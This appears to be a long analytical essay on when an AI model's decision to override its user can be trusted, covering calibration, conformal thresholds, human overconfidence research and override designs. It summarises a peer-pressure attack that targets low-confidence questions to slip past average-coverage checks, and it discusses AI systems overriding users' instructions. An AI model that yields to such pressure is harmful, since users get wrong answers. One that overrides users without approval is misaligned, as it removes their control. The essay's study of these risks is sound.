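The company may *update the model*, but *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the model must stay fixed. The company may change an assistant without renaming it, which may be why Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when Kim and colleagues repeated their test of references. After each update, the developer needs to run the new version on the past cases and choose the threshold again.

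*Users may adapt* to the assistant. Suppose the past cases are all disputes, and the assistant wrongly overrides the user in 5% of them. Users then learn where it is reliable and stop raising half of such disputes, all from cases where it was right. Wrong overrides now make up 10% of the remaining disputes, although neither the assistant nor the threshold has changed.

In a long task, later turns depend on earlier ones. If an agent wrongly decides that a folder is rubbish, it may override the user about every file inside. A developer with 199 decisions from ten conversations therefore has much less evidence than one with 199 separate cases. The developer could solve this by counting each conversation as one case, with a loss of 1 if it contains any wrong override, but a 5% target would then require at least 19 conversations.

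### Pressure from other speakers

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) show that a guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. They tested four open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. They set the threshold using answers the models gave alone, so that the prediction set contained the right answer 90% of the time. Then they repeated the questions with an invented conversation in which other speakers all gave the same answer, with lines such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

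The share of sets containing the right answer fell to 74% when the speakers all gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or all gave the right answer. The wrong answers had lowered the probability that the models assigned to the right one, often by enough to remove it from the set.

The drop was larger on questions where the models had been unsure but had still kept the right answer. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to form one combined system. On these questions, the share of the combined system's sets that contained the right answer fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find such questions without knowing the answers by asking them first and noting the system's confidence. Attacking the least confident 10% cut the share on those questions from 92% to 52% but lowered the overall share only from 90% to 86%, which a developer watching the average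 might overlook.

The researchers also tested a rule like the robot's, under which the system acts if only one option remains and otherwise refers the question to a person. The system acted on the wrong answer in 12% of the cases where the pressure had changed its preferred answer from right to wrong. A larger Qwen model, tested separately, did so in 71% of such cases, although it had been the most confident of the models when answering alone.

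These models yielded too easily, which is the opposite of a wrong override. But a developer who sets an override threshold using undisputed answers makes the same mistake, because a user's objection can change the assistant's confidence just as the invented speakers did. The direction of the error may differ, since models also tend to favour answers they have already given. Hu and Su tested small open models facing unanimous opposition, and one of the four, Gemma, kept 90% overall when it had its own threshold.

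### Weighted and online versions

*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for a change in the mix of cases. It gives each past case a weight equal to how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were before. Suppose that 20 of the 199 past cases were medical and that 4 of the 9 wrong overrides were among them. If medical questions rise to 30% of requests, the expected rate of wrong overrides is

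0.3 × (4 ÷ 20) + 0.7 × (5 ÷ 179) = 8%

so the developer should raise the threshold. This assumes that the developer knows the new mix, that the past cases include every kind of request, and that the assistant is still as accurate on each kind as before. No weighting can make up for a topic with no past cases.

Weighting does not help against the pressure that Hu and Su studied, because the mix of questions has not changed and every weight equals 1. A developer could count the other speakers' messages as part of the question, but an attacker can change those messages at any time, so there is no stable mix to estimate. Setting a separate threshold for each model did not solve the problem either, since still only 61% of the sets for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral contained the right answer.

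*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends risk control to data that are not exchangeable. Hu and Su cite a related result by Barber and colleagues, which bounds the loss of coverage based on how far the data are from exchangeable. To use such a bound, a developer needs some idea of that distance, which is hard to estimate for changes that have not happened yet.

Hu and Su did find one correction that worked, which was to set the threshold on answers given under the same pressure. The table shows its effect on the combined system.

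| Threshold set on | Tested | Right answer in set | Same, doubtful questions | Acts without referring to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given alone | Alone | 90% | 87% | 44.6% |
| Answers given alone | Under pressure | 76% | 47% | 9.2% |
| Answers under pressure | Under pressure | 90% | 84% | 3.6% |

The correction restored the overall guarantee, but the system then referred nearly every question to a person. The correction also requires knowing which questions will come under pressure, and a defender who knew that could discard them. Ordinary disputes are easier to handle because the assistant can see that the user disagrees. A developer can therefore collect past disputes and set a threshold for them alone, though the assistant may then rarely override users.

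*Online* versions adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, and do not need exchangeability. In a simple version for a 5% target, the developer raises the threshold by 0.0095 after each wrong override and lowers it by 0.0005 after every other request. These changes cancel out when 5% of requests end in a wrong override. The assistant never overrides when the threshold is above 1, so the threshold cannot rise much higher than that. Over 10,000 requests, this limits wrong overrides to about 600, or 6%, for any sequence of requests. Over longer periods, the limit gets closer to 5%.

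This limit covers only the long-run average, so the assistant could be right for months and then wrongly override many users on the day an important fact changes. It also limits errors as a share of all requests, so the share of overrides that are wrong may be much higher. Hu and Su list online methods among the possible defences against pressure, but have not tested them.

An online rule also requires someone to notice each wrong override. If users notice only a quarter of them, the threshold settles where the recorded rate is 5% and the true rate is about 20%. The threshold rises only after an override has gone wrong, so the rule offers little protection against a first mistake that cannot be undone.

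## What research on human overconfidence can and cannot teach

Choosing an override threshold requires a record of how earlier decisions turned out. Researchers have kept such records on people since the 1920s, including people who overruled a formula because they thought they knew better. Some of their findings apply to AI assistants. But "overconfidence" refers to three different errors in this research, and a person can make one while making the opposite of another.

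### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. *Overestimation* means thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes it was five. *Overplacement* means exaggerating how much better you are than other people. *Overprecision* means being too sure that a belief is accurate. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range is usually too narrow. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

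An assistant's decision to override depends mostly on placement, because it has to judge whether it or the user is more likely to be right. If it overestimates both its own odds and the user's by the same factor, the errors cancel. Precision matters more when the assistant decides whether to ask first. In the off-switch game, the robot that underestimated its uncertainty had the correct best guess but still asked too rarely.

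Moore and Healy measured all three errors in 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes of varying difficulty. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The last column shows how much they exaggerated their advantage over that person, after allowing for any real difference.

| Quiz | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimation | Overplacement |
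|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Their estimates of both therefore stay close to what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others stay closer.

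An assistant that shared this human pattern would override too readily on easy questions, because it would underrate its user more than itself. Suppose both are right on 95% of some easy yes/no questions and their errors are independent, so each is right in half of their disagreements. If the assistant puts its own accuracy at 90% and the user's at 80%, it will expect to be right in 69% of them. On hard questions where both are right 60% of the time, it might estimate 70% for itself and 80% for the user. It would then expect to be right in only 37% of their disagreements and would defer too often, even though it overrates its own accuracy.

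Most tests compare a model's confidence only with its own accuracy, so they would miss overplacement, which means overrating oneself relative to others. The nearest evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models gave the same answer a higher rating when it appeared as their own. That looks like overplacement, but the models were rating answers and had no particular user to compare themselves with.

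### The hard–easy effect

People are typically moderately overconfident in single answers. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are right about 60% of the time when they state 70% confidence, and about 75% of the time when they state 90%. When they claim to be certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time, yet they have been willing to bet money on those answers.

Overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people were overconfident on general-knowledge questions when they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more. Current models show the same hard–easy pattern. In people, regression to the mean can produce this pattern even without vanity.

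A student usually gets 70% on tests and has only a rough impression of how each one went. Because the impression is unreliable, she moves her estimate only halfway from 70% towards her true score.

| Test | True score | Her estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Easy | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

She has no bias on average, and moving halfway may be the best she can do with such evidence. This is the same shrinkage that corrected for the optimizer's curse. If a developer saw only the hard test and subtracted 10 points from all her estimates, her error on the easy test would double.

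Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), showed that even a perfect judge would display the hard-easy effect. Suppose a judge has a 75% chance of being right on every question in two 20-question tests, and says so each time. By luck, she gets 12 right on one test and 18 on the other. She then looks overconfident by 15 percentage points on the "hard" test and underconfident by 15 on the "easy" one.

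Merkle proved that the hard-easy effect, in which a judge is more overconfident on harder tests, appears whenever average confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. In one of his examples, the effect could disappear only if the random error in a judge's stated confidence had a variance of at least 0.167, but estimates for real people range from 0.015 to 0.03. He concludes that nearly every judge will show the effect in any realistic experiment, so it cannot be used to tell how a judge arrived at their confidence. Finding it in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model has anything like human pride.

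Luck cannot explain all of the effect in models, because the effect also appeared in LifeEval, where Michael and colleagues knew the true probabilities. They also measured how steeply overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means it did not grow and 1 means roughly that confidence stayed the same however hard the question was. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, the reasoning models averaged 0.168, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. Developers can therefore largely remove this insensitivity to difficulty, at least on questions whose wording makes the difficulty plain.

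### The broken leg

In a 1954 book on whether experts or statistical formulas make better predictions, the psychologist Paul Meehl used the example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on his past habits gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg would put it near zero. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) re-examines Meehl's book.

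Meehl accepted that experts may notice broken legs. He replied that anyone can count how often their hunches come true, and formulas have done better in such counts. In the earliest study he found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 facts, such as whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. Burgess compared this total with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come up for parole.

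| Prediction | Formula right | First psychiatrist right | Second psychiatrist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will keep to parole | 86% | 85% | 80% |
| Will violate parole | 51% | 30% | 51% |

The formula did at least as well on each count, even though it had to classify every man while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain. Recht also cites a review by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 comparisons from many fields. Formulas were more accurate by about five points or more in 46% of the comparisons, and experts were more accurate by that much in fewer than 6%. The two were roughly level in the rest.

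Experts can spot real broken legs and still be less accurate overall than the formula. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no predictions right, and an expert overrules it in 30 cases where a fact outside its data has made it wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But suppose the expert also overrules it in 70 other cases, seeing exceptions where there are none. The formula would have been right in about 65 of those, so accuracy falls to 87%.

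Recht argues that Meehl's contest between experts and statistical rules was close to rigged in the rules' favour. A statistical rule maximises the average rate of success on past cases, and the contest scores both sides by their average success on new ones. As long as the future resembles the past, the rule can hardly lose. This is a good reason not to treat the results as proof that experts see nothing useful. It is a weaker objection when the question is whether a policy of overriding users does more good than harm over many cases, because that also depends on averages.

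These studies do not show that an assistant should prevail over its user merely because it is a statistical system. Meehl compared experts with formulas only when both had the same information and the question had a short list of possible outcomes. He considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Users often know things that the assistant doesn't, so in many disputes the user is the one who knows the fact that should change the prediction. An assistant that departs from an instruction is in the position of an expert who overrides a formula, because following the instruction is usually right and the assistant believes it has found an exception.

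### Managers and judges who overrule a recommendation

Hiring managers face a similar choice when they can depart from a recommendation. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the rating. Half of all workers in these jobs left within 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which suggests that the ratings were informative.

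The study counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over either. It divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and vacancies, which gave an average exception rate of 22%. The rate varied a good deal among the 445 managers. Compared with colleagues at the same site who had similar applicants, managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time.

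Hoffman and colleagues tested whether managers made exceptions because the green applicants in front of them were unusually weak. They looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. At the firms that recorded output per hour, frequent exceptions were not associated with more productive hires.

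The study was observational, and the firms did not record job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and a yellow one took the job, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager did not choose to make one. However, the result held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. The study also cannot separate overconfidence from favouritism, because a manager who trusts their own interviews too much may hire the same applicants as one who prefers people who share their hobbies.

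Some people do override well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. All the judges held the same office and had the same power to overrule, so an observer could not have used either to decide whose overrides to trust.

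### What improves human calibration

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated people. They state a chance of rain every day, find out within a day whether it rained, and do this thousands of times. When experienced American forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on close to 70% of those days.

Prompt feedback does not always work so well. Moore and Healy's students learned their own score and the other person's after every quiz, and earned more for accurate predictions. Their estimates did not steadily improve over the 18 quizzes. In the first round of three, they overestimated their scores on hard quizzes by 1.15 points, and in the last by 0.63, but the trend was not statistically significant. The difficulty changed unpredictably from quiz to quiz, so one score was little help in estimating the next. A weather forecaster, by contrast, sees the same patterns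 again and again and can learn what each tends to bring.

An assistant's overrides resemble the quizzes more than the forecasts, because they cover many subjects and the assistant often gets no feedback on how they turned out.

Asking people for a reason against their answer can also reduce overconfidence, and it needs no feedback. In an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Calibration improved only for those who had to write a reason against. People seem to collect support for an answer once they have chosen it and to neglect evidence against it unless they are made to consider it. Prompting coding agents to search for bugs is similar and has had mixed results.

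### People and models on the same tasks

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) describes how Cash and colleagues gave the same tasks to people and to four families of models over two years. The tasks included trivia, predictions of American football results and a drawing-recognition game. People and models both tended to expect better scores than they got. Afterwards, people brought their estimates closer to their actual scores. Cash gives the example of someone who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15 and then guesses 16. The models mostly did not adjust their estimates, and some became more confident.

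Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes the most extreme case. Gemini expected to recognise about 10 of 20 drawings, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised 14. An assistant like that could fail repeatedly at a task and still be just as confident when it contradicts its user about the next step.

In some respects, the models judged themselves better than people did. Across the five studies, their confidence was slightly closer to their accuracy than people's was, and slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) reported early results for the football predictions in which ChatGPT was well calibrated and people were a little underconfident. The models are also old now. In Kaddour and colleagues' more recent tests, Gemini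 3 Pro's average estimate did fall after the programming tasks, though it stayed far too high.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to the difficulty of a question than human confidence is. Telling a model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, shifted its confidence in line with stereotypes while its accuracy stayed the same. An assistant instructed to act as a senior engineer might therefore override its users more often without its judgment being any more accurate.

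The same study reduced overconfidence by asking the model for its confidence in one prompt and then for its answer in another, so that its own answer could not inflate the rating. This could help an assistant decide how far to trust itself on a type of question, but a rating given before the answer cannot show whether that particular answer is right.

Models' confidence ratings may be poor partly because models fail to express information they hold internally. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* raises this possibility. Miao and Ungar's experiments support it, since models' activations gave a better estimate of accuracy than their stated confidence did.

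### Where the analogy breaks down

Developers can ask a model the same question 50 times without it remembering its earlier answers, which psychologists cannot do with a manager. They can also hide its first answer, attribute that answer to someone else, and retrain the model on how its decisions turned out. Oppenheimer, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, suggests that models might judge themselves better after thousands or millions of trials. Millions of trials would be far more practice than any forecaster gets.

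A model can also build up a much longer record of overrides than a person can. If a manager has overruled a test 100 times and been right 70 times, the standard error of that success rate is 4.6 percentage points. For a model with the same success rate over 100,000 independent overrides, the standard error is 0.14 points.

But a model's overrides are rarely independent, because many users raise the same issue and get the same reply. If the 100,000 overrides consist of 1,000 issues that each came up 100 times, with the same outcome every time, the record contains only 1,000 independent observations. The standard error is then 1.4 points, ten times what it would be if all the overrides were independent.

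Repeating one model's answer to many users also concentrates the harm. If 1,000 clients each ask a different human adviser the same question, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of wrongly overruling the client, about 100 clients will be wrongly overruled, and very rarely more than 130. If all 1,000 consult one model that gives everyone the same answer, and that answer has a 10% chance of being a wrong override, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrongly overruled and a 90% chance that none are.

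A client who doubts a human adviser can ask another, who may well not share the mistake, but a user who checks with a colleague's copy of the same assistant will probably get the same wrong answer. Retraining can correct such an error for every user at once, but a bad update spreads just as widely, as happened in April 2025 when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

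## What would justify trusting an assistant's decision to override

Each version of an assistant needs its own good record in real disagreements with users before it is trusted to override them, because an update can change how the assistant treats every user at once. Accuracy on a benchmark is poor evidence because no user disagrees with the model in a benchmark test. Calibration across all its answers is not enough either, since an assistant can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident when users disagree with it.

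The most important figure is how often the assistant's overrides are wrong, measured separately for each field and level of harm. An assistant might be trusted to correct a user's arithmetic but not their tax return, or to rename a file but not delete it.

Before letting an assistant override anyone, a developer can build a record of how often its overrides would have been right. When the assistant disagrees with an instruction, it follows the instruction or asks the user, and logs what it would have done instead and how sure it was. Someone then establishes whether the assistant or the user was right. The developer should pick the cases to check at random, because a record built from complaints leaves out every mistake that users missed.

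The developer can use the same log to check whether the assistant tends to be more confident in good overrides than in bad ones. If it does, the developer can permit only the most confident overrides in a field, perhaps using a confidence threshold set by conformal prediction. If it doesn't, the developer has to permit or forbid all overrides in that field.

After an assistant is updated, some of the evidence for trusting its overrides has to be new. The updated version may have been trained on the stored records of past disputes, and it will disagree with users about different things than the old version did.

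### How many overrides it takes

About 60 independent overrides without an error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an assistant's true error rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance that n overrides would all be right would be 0.95 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. Concluding that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 overrides without an error.

Overriding does more good than harm only if the error rate is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain from a right override and L is the loss from a wrong one. The table gives the number of overrides needed for 95% confidence that the error rate is below this limit.

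| Loss from a wrong override | Highest acceptable error rate | Needed with no errors | Needed with one error | Needed with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4G | 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 19G | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99G | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 999G | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The developer has to fix the number of cases and how many errors are allowed before testing begins. Otherwise they could keep testing until the record happened to pass.

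Small tests also reject good assistants. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 overrides without a mistake. A test of 181 overrides that allows up to four errors protects users equally well against an assistant at the 5% limit, and the assistant with the 2% error rate passes it 70% of the time.

Dividing the record by field and level of harm increases the number of overrides needed. Five fields and three levels of harm make 15 combinations. If the true error rate were 5% in all of them, there would be a 53% chance that at least one passed a 59-case test by luck. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would need 111 overrides without an error in each combination, or 1,665 in total.

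### Rare and irreversible cases

The more harm a wrong override does, the more cases a developer needs to justify trusting the assistant, but the most harmful cases tend to be rare. Suppose each company has one real dispute a year with its agent about deleting a live database. If a wrong deletion loses 999 times as much as a right one gains, the developer needs 2,995 disputes, which would take 1,000 companies about three years to collect. The developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

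Logging what the agent would have done, instead of letting it act, at least prevents damage during the test. Otherwise, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would wrongly delete about 30 databases in the test that disqualified it.

Developers can stage extra disputes, but these are good evidence only if they resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way in both. Mowshowitz quotes a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. If models reliably followed this rule, staged disputes would be better evidence of how they behave in use.

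A long record of harmless overrides does not show that an agent can be trusted with riskier ones. An agent that is nearly always right to archive an email may still be a poor judge of whether anyone needs a database. If a developer cannot collect enough cases of a riskier kind of override to test the agent's judgment, the agent should need the user's approval for it.

### Deciding who was right

Checking the facts settles many disputes, but the check has to be more accurate than the standard the assistant is held to. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used a Gemini model to judge whether agents had succeeded, and its verdicts agreed with human experts' 90% to 95% of the time. If an assistant is wrong in 1% of its overrides, and the judge mislabels 5% of correct overrides and 5% of wrong ones, the measured error rate will be about 6%.

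When a dispute is about the user's own goals, the user is the authority, but the user's answer may depend on when they are asked. Imagine that 100 users each tell an assistant to send an angry email, and it sends none of them. That evening, 90 users still want their email sent. A week later, 60 are glad it wasn't. The assistant's error rate is 90% by the evening's answers and 40% by the later ones.

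Before testing an assistant's overrides, the developer should decide which of the user's judgments to score them against. A reasonable choice is what the user decides after seeing the relevant facts but before anything happens. Whoever asks the user should present the options neutrally and not reveal which one the assistant prefers. Otherwise, a persuasive assistant could improve its score by changing users' minds. For example, if an informed user still wants an email sent, an override that stopped it would have been wrong about what the user wanted.

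The user's verdict alone is not enough, because an override may also affect other people, such as the person who would have received the email.

### Training better confidence

A developer whose assistant falls short of the standard can try to improve its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning so that it depends on the model's stated confidence, q, as well as its answer:

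reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

Some other penalties would undermine this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, but it could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

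Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions with missing or distracting evidence, and compared it with a copy rewarded only for right answers. The first model had a calibration error of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for the copy, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia, the first model's calibration error was 21 points, compared with 46 for the copy, and its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50. Its ability to rank answers carried over to new kinds of question almost intact, but it lost much of its calibration.

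In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, a version that was first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

Zhang and colleagues computed an agent's confidence without retraining the model. They took the token probabilities from every step the agent took and reduced them to 48 numbers, such as how sharply the probabilities changed between steps and how high they were at the start and end. A weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to past runs with known outcomes, estimated the chance of success.

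On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the method reduced calibration error to 3 points, from 66 for stated confidence. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the method mostly lowered confidence for successes and failures alike and was only slightly better at identifying failures.

It was hard to predict where the method would work without refitting. A version fitted to simple factual questions had a calibration error of 7 points on questions that combine several facts, but 30 on graduate-level science. Another, fitted to multiple-choice exam questions, had an error of 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which the researchers had classed as a similar task, but 3 points on a set they had classed as different. It still ranked answers on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version fitted to that test did.

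A version fitted to seven sets of questions did better on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that was not among them, with a calibration error of 12 points and an AUROC of 0.65. Because the score describes a finished run, it can help an agent decide whether to submit its work, but it comes too late to prevent a bad deletion during the run.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen agent to estimate at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The reward depended on how close that estimate was to the eventual outcome. In simulated household chores, calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the exact reward. Average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

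The agent's early confidence was somewhat more informative after training. The share of its most confident early steps that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The gain came from recognising which chores it would fail. The agent got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore, although in a set of text-based games it gained some of that ability in the first few steps.

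Hathidara trained the agent separately in each simulation, so these results do not show whether its confidence would hold up on a new kind of task. The agent was also overconfident on the steps where it was most confident, which are the steps a high override threshold would select.

The first two studies suggest that ranking holds up better than calibration when the task changes. This is encouraging because a developer can recalibrate a good ranking with a modest number of cases from the new field. But all three studies measured success at tasks with a fixed goal, and none included a user who disagreed.

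### Designs that need less confidence

An assistant can often use its knowledge without overriding anyone. It can comply and state its disagreement, ask before acting, take only steps the user can undo, or wait for outside confirmation.

The table applies these designs to the earlier example, in which an assistant is right on 90% of 1,000 yes/no questions and its user on 80%. They disagree 260 times, and the assistant is right in 180 of those cases. Correctly changing the user's choice gains G, and wrongly changing it loses 4G. The rates at which users read, accept and notice things are invented.

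| Design | Right changes | Wrong changes | Total, compared with always deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override every time | 180 | 80 | −140G |
| Ask first; user accepts 60% of right corrections and 10% of wrong ones | 108 | 8 | +76G, minus the burden of 260 questions |
| Comply and state the disagreement; user reads half the notes and then responds as above | 54 | 4 | +38G |
| Override reversibly; user undoes every mistake, losing 0.5G each time | 180 | 80 | +140G |
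| Override reversibly; user notices only a quarter of the mistakes | 180 | 80 | −70G |
| Override only if an independent check, right 95% of the time, agrees | 171 | 4 | +155G, minus the expense of 260 checks |

Asking is worthwhile here if each question takes up less than about 0.29G worth of the user's time and attention. Users also have to think about each question. If they tire of prompts and approve everything, all 80 wrong changes go through, and the result is as bad as overriding every time, plus 260 interruptions. Qu and colleagues found much less overeager action in a coding product that asks, but a benchmark cannot show whether people still read the questions after a month.

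Reversible overrides depend just as heavily on the user's attention, because users can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed. An assistant that makes such overrides should report each change prominently and keep the old version until the user has had a fair chance to object.

An assistant needs the least confidence in its own judgment when it complies under protest. This suits work the user can redo, such as a draft or a chart. It is a poor choice for a payment the user can't get back, and the assistant should raise its objection before making one.

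An outside check does best in the table only because its errors are independent of the assistant's. Running a program's tests or looking up a date may provide that independence. No search or test can establish what the user wants, so the assistant usually has to ask the user when that is in dispute.

### Intelligent disobedience

Sometimes there is no time to ask. A guide dog learns to refuse its handler's command to walk forward when a car is coming, which trainers and researchers call *intelligent disobedience*. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should be capable of it too, and sets out five steps from earlier work with Peter Stone:

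1. *Global objectives*: keep standing goals in view, such as the handler's safety.
2. *Local objectives*: work out what the handler wants now, such as reaching a shop.
3. *Plan recognition*: infer how the handler means to get there.
4. *Consistency check*: see whether that plan conflicts with either kind of objective.
5. *Mediation*: if it does, propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

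Mirsky gives the example of a guide robot whose handler, on the way to a shop, asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. A robot that checked only the next command would make the turn and then have to refuse at the crossing. A robot that had inferred the handler's plan could suggest a different route at once, and the handler would still reach the shop.

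The steps describe what a system has to work out, but not how sure it has to be. Errors can also accumulate. A robot that gets each of the first four steps right 95% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 81% of the time.

The guide dog is an unusually favourable case for trusting an override. It can see a car that the handler can't, both want the handler to be safe, and an unnecessary stop wastes only a few seconds. Trainers can also rehearse the situation many times.

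Mirsky finds that most machines that take over from their operators are vehicles, and attributes this to navigation's clear goals, well-defined rules and immediate sensor data. In surgery, education and mental health, goals are more complex and feedback is sparse or late, so designers tend to build systems that comply with their users.

Another of Mirsky's examples is much less persuasive. A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user has already considered and rejected the change, may have a legal reason for the wording, and may not notice the alteration before signing. The override also conflicts with Mirsky's account of such tools, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction. The checker could instead warn the user again before they send the document.

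Mirsky would begin with settings in which the system and the people share goals, and would set clear limits on what the system may do alone and leave ultimate control with its human designers. An ability to disobey also creates a new weakness, since an attacker might use it to get a system to bypass its safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, a model facing an unclear, sensitive or costly action should disclose its assumption or ask the user instead of deciding silently, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user when a bill arrives with changed bank details. Preferences a model infers from context may never outweigh explicit instructions of the same or higher rank.

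In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions purely literally fails to use its abilities in unforeseen situations, where people need them most. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model undermines human agency if it decides for itself what a person wants without telling them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

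These rules reduce the need for accurate confidence but do not remove it. A model has to recognise that a situation is unclear before it can ask about it, and an overconfident model may not. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. Few people would want an agent to send money to a new account without asking, but it is harder to say what the agent should do if the user has told it to stop asking about bills.

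The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the company says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. A user therefore cannot treat the Spec as evidence that an assistant will ask.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. An approach based on character probably leaves more decisions to the model's judgment. If so, its success depends more on whether the model can tell when its judgment is good.

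### When deference does harm

Too much deference can also hurt people. An assistant that enters a doctor's mistyped dose without comment fails both the doctor and the patient, who had no say in the matter and may be injured. But Mirsky notes that people may find requests for clarification intrusive or distracting, especially if they are frequent or badly timed.

Critics of a strict standard could also argue that users never have to prove their own reliability. If an assistant is more reliable than its user, mistakes that it could have corrected will stand while the evidence is being collected.

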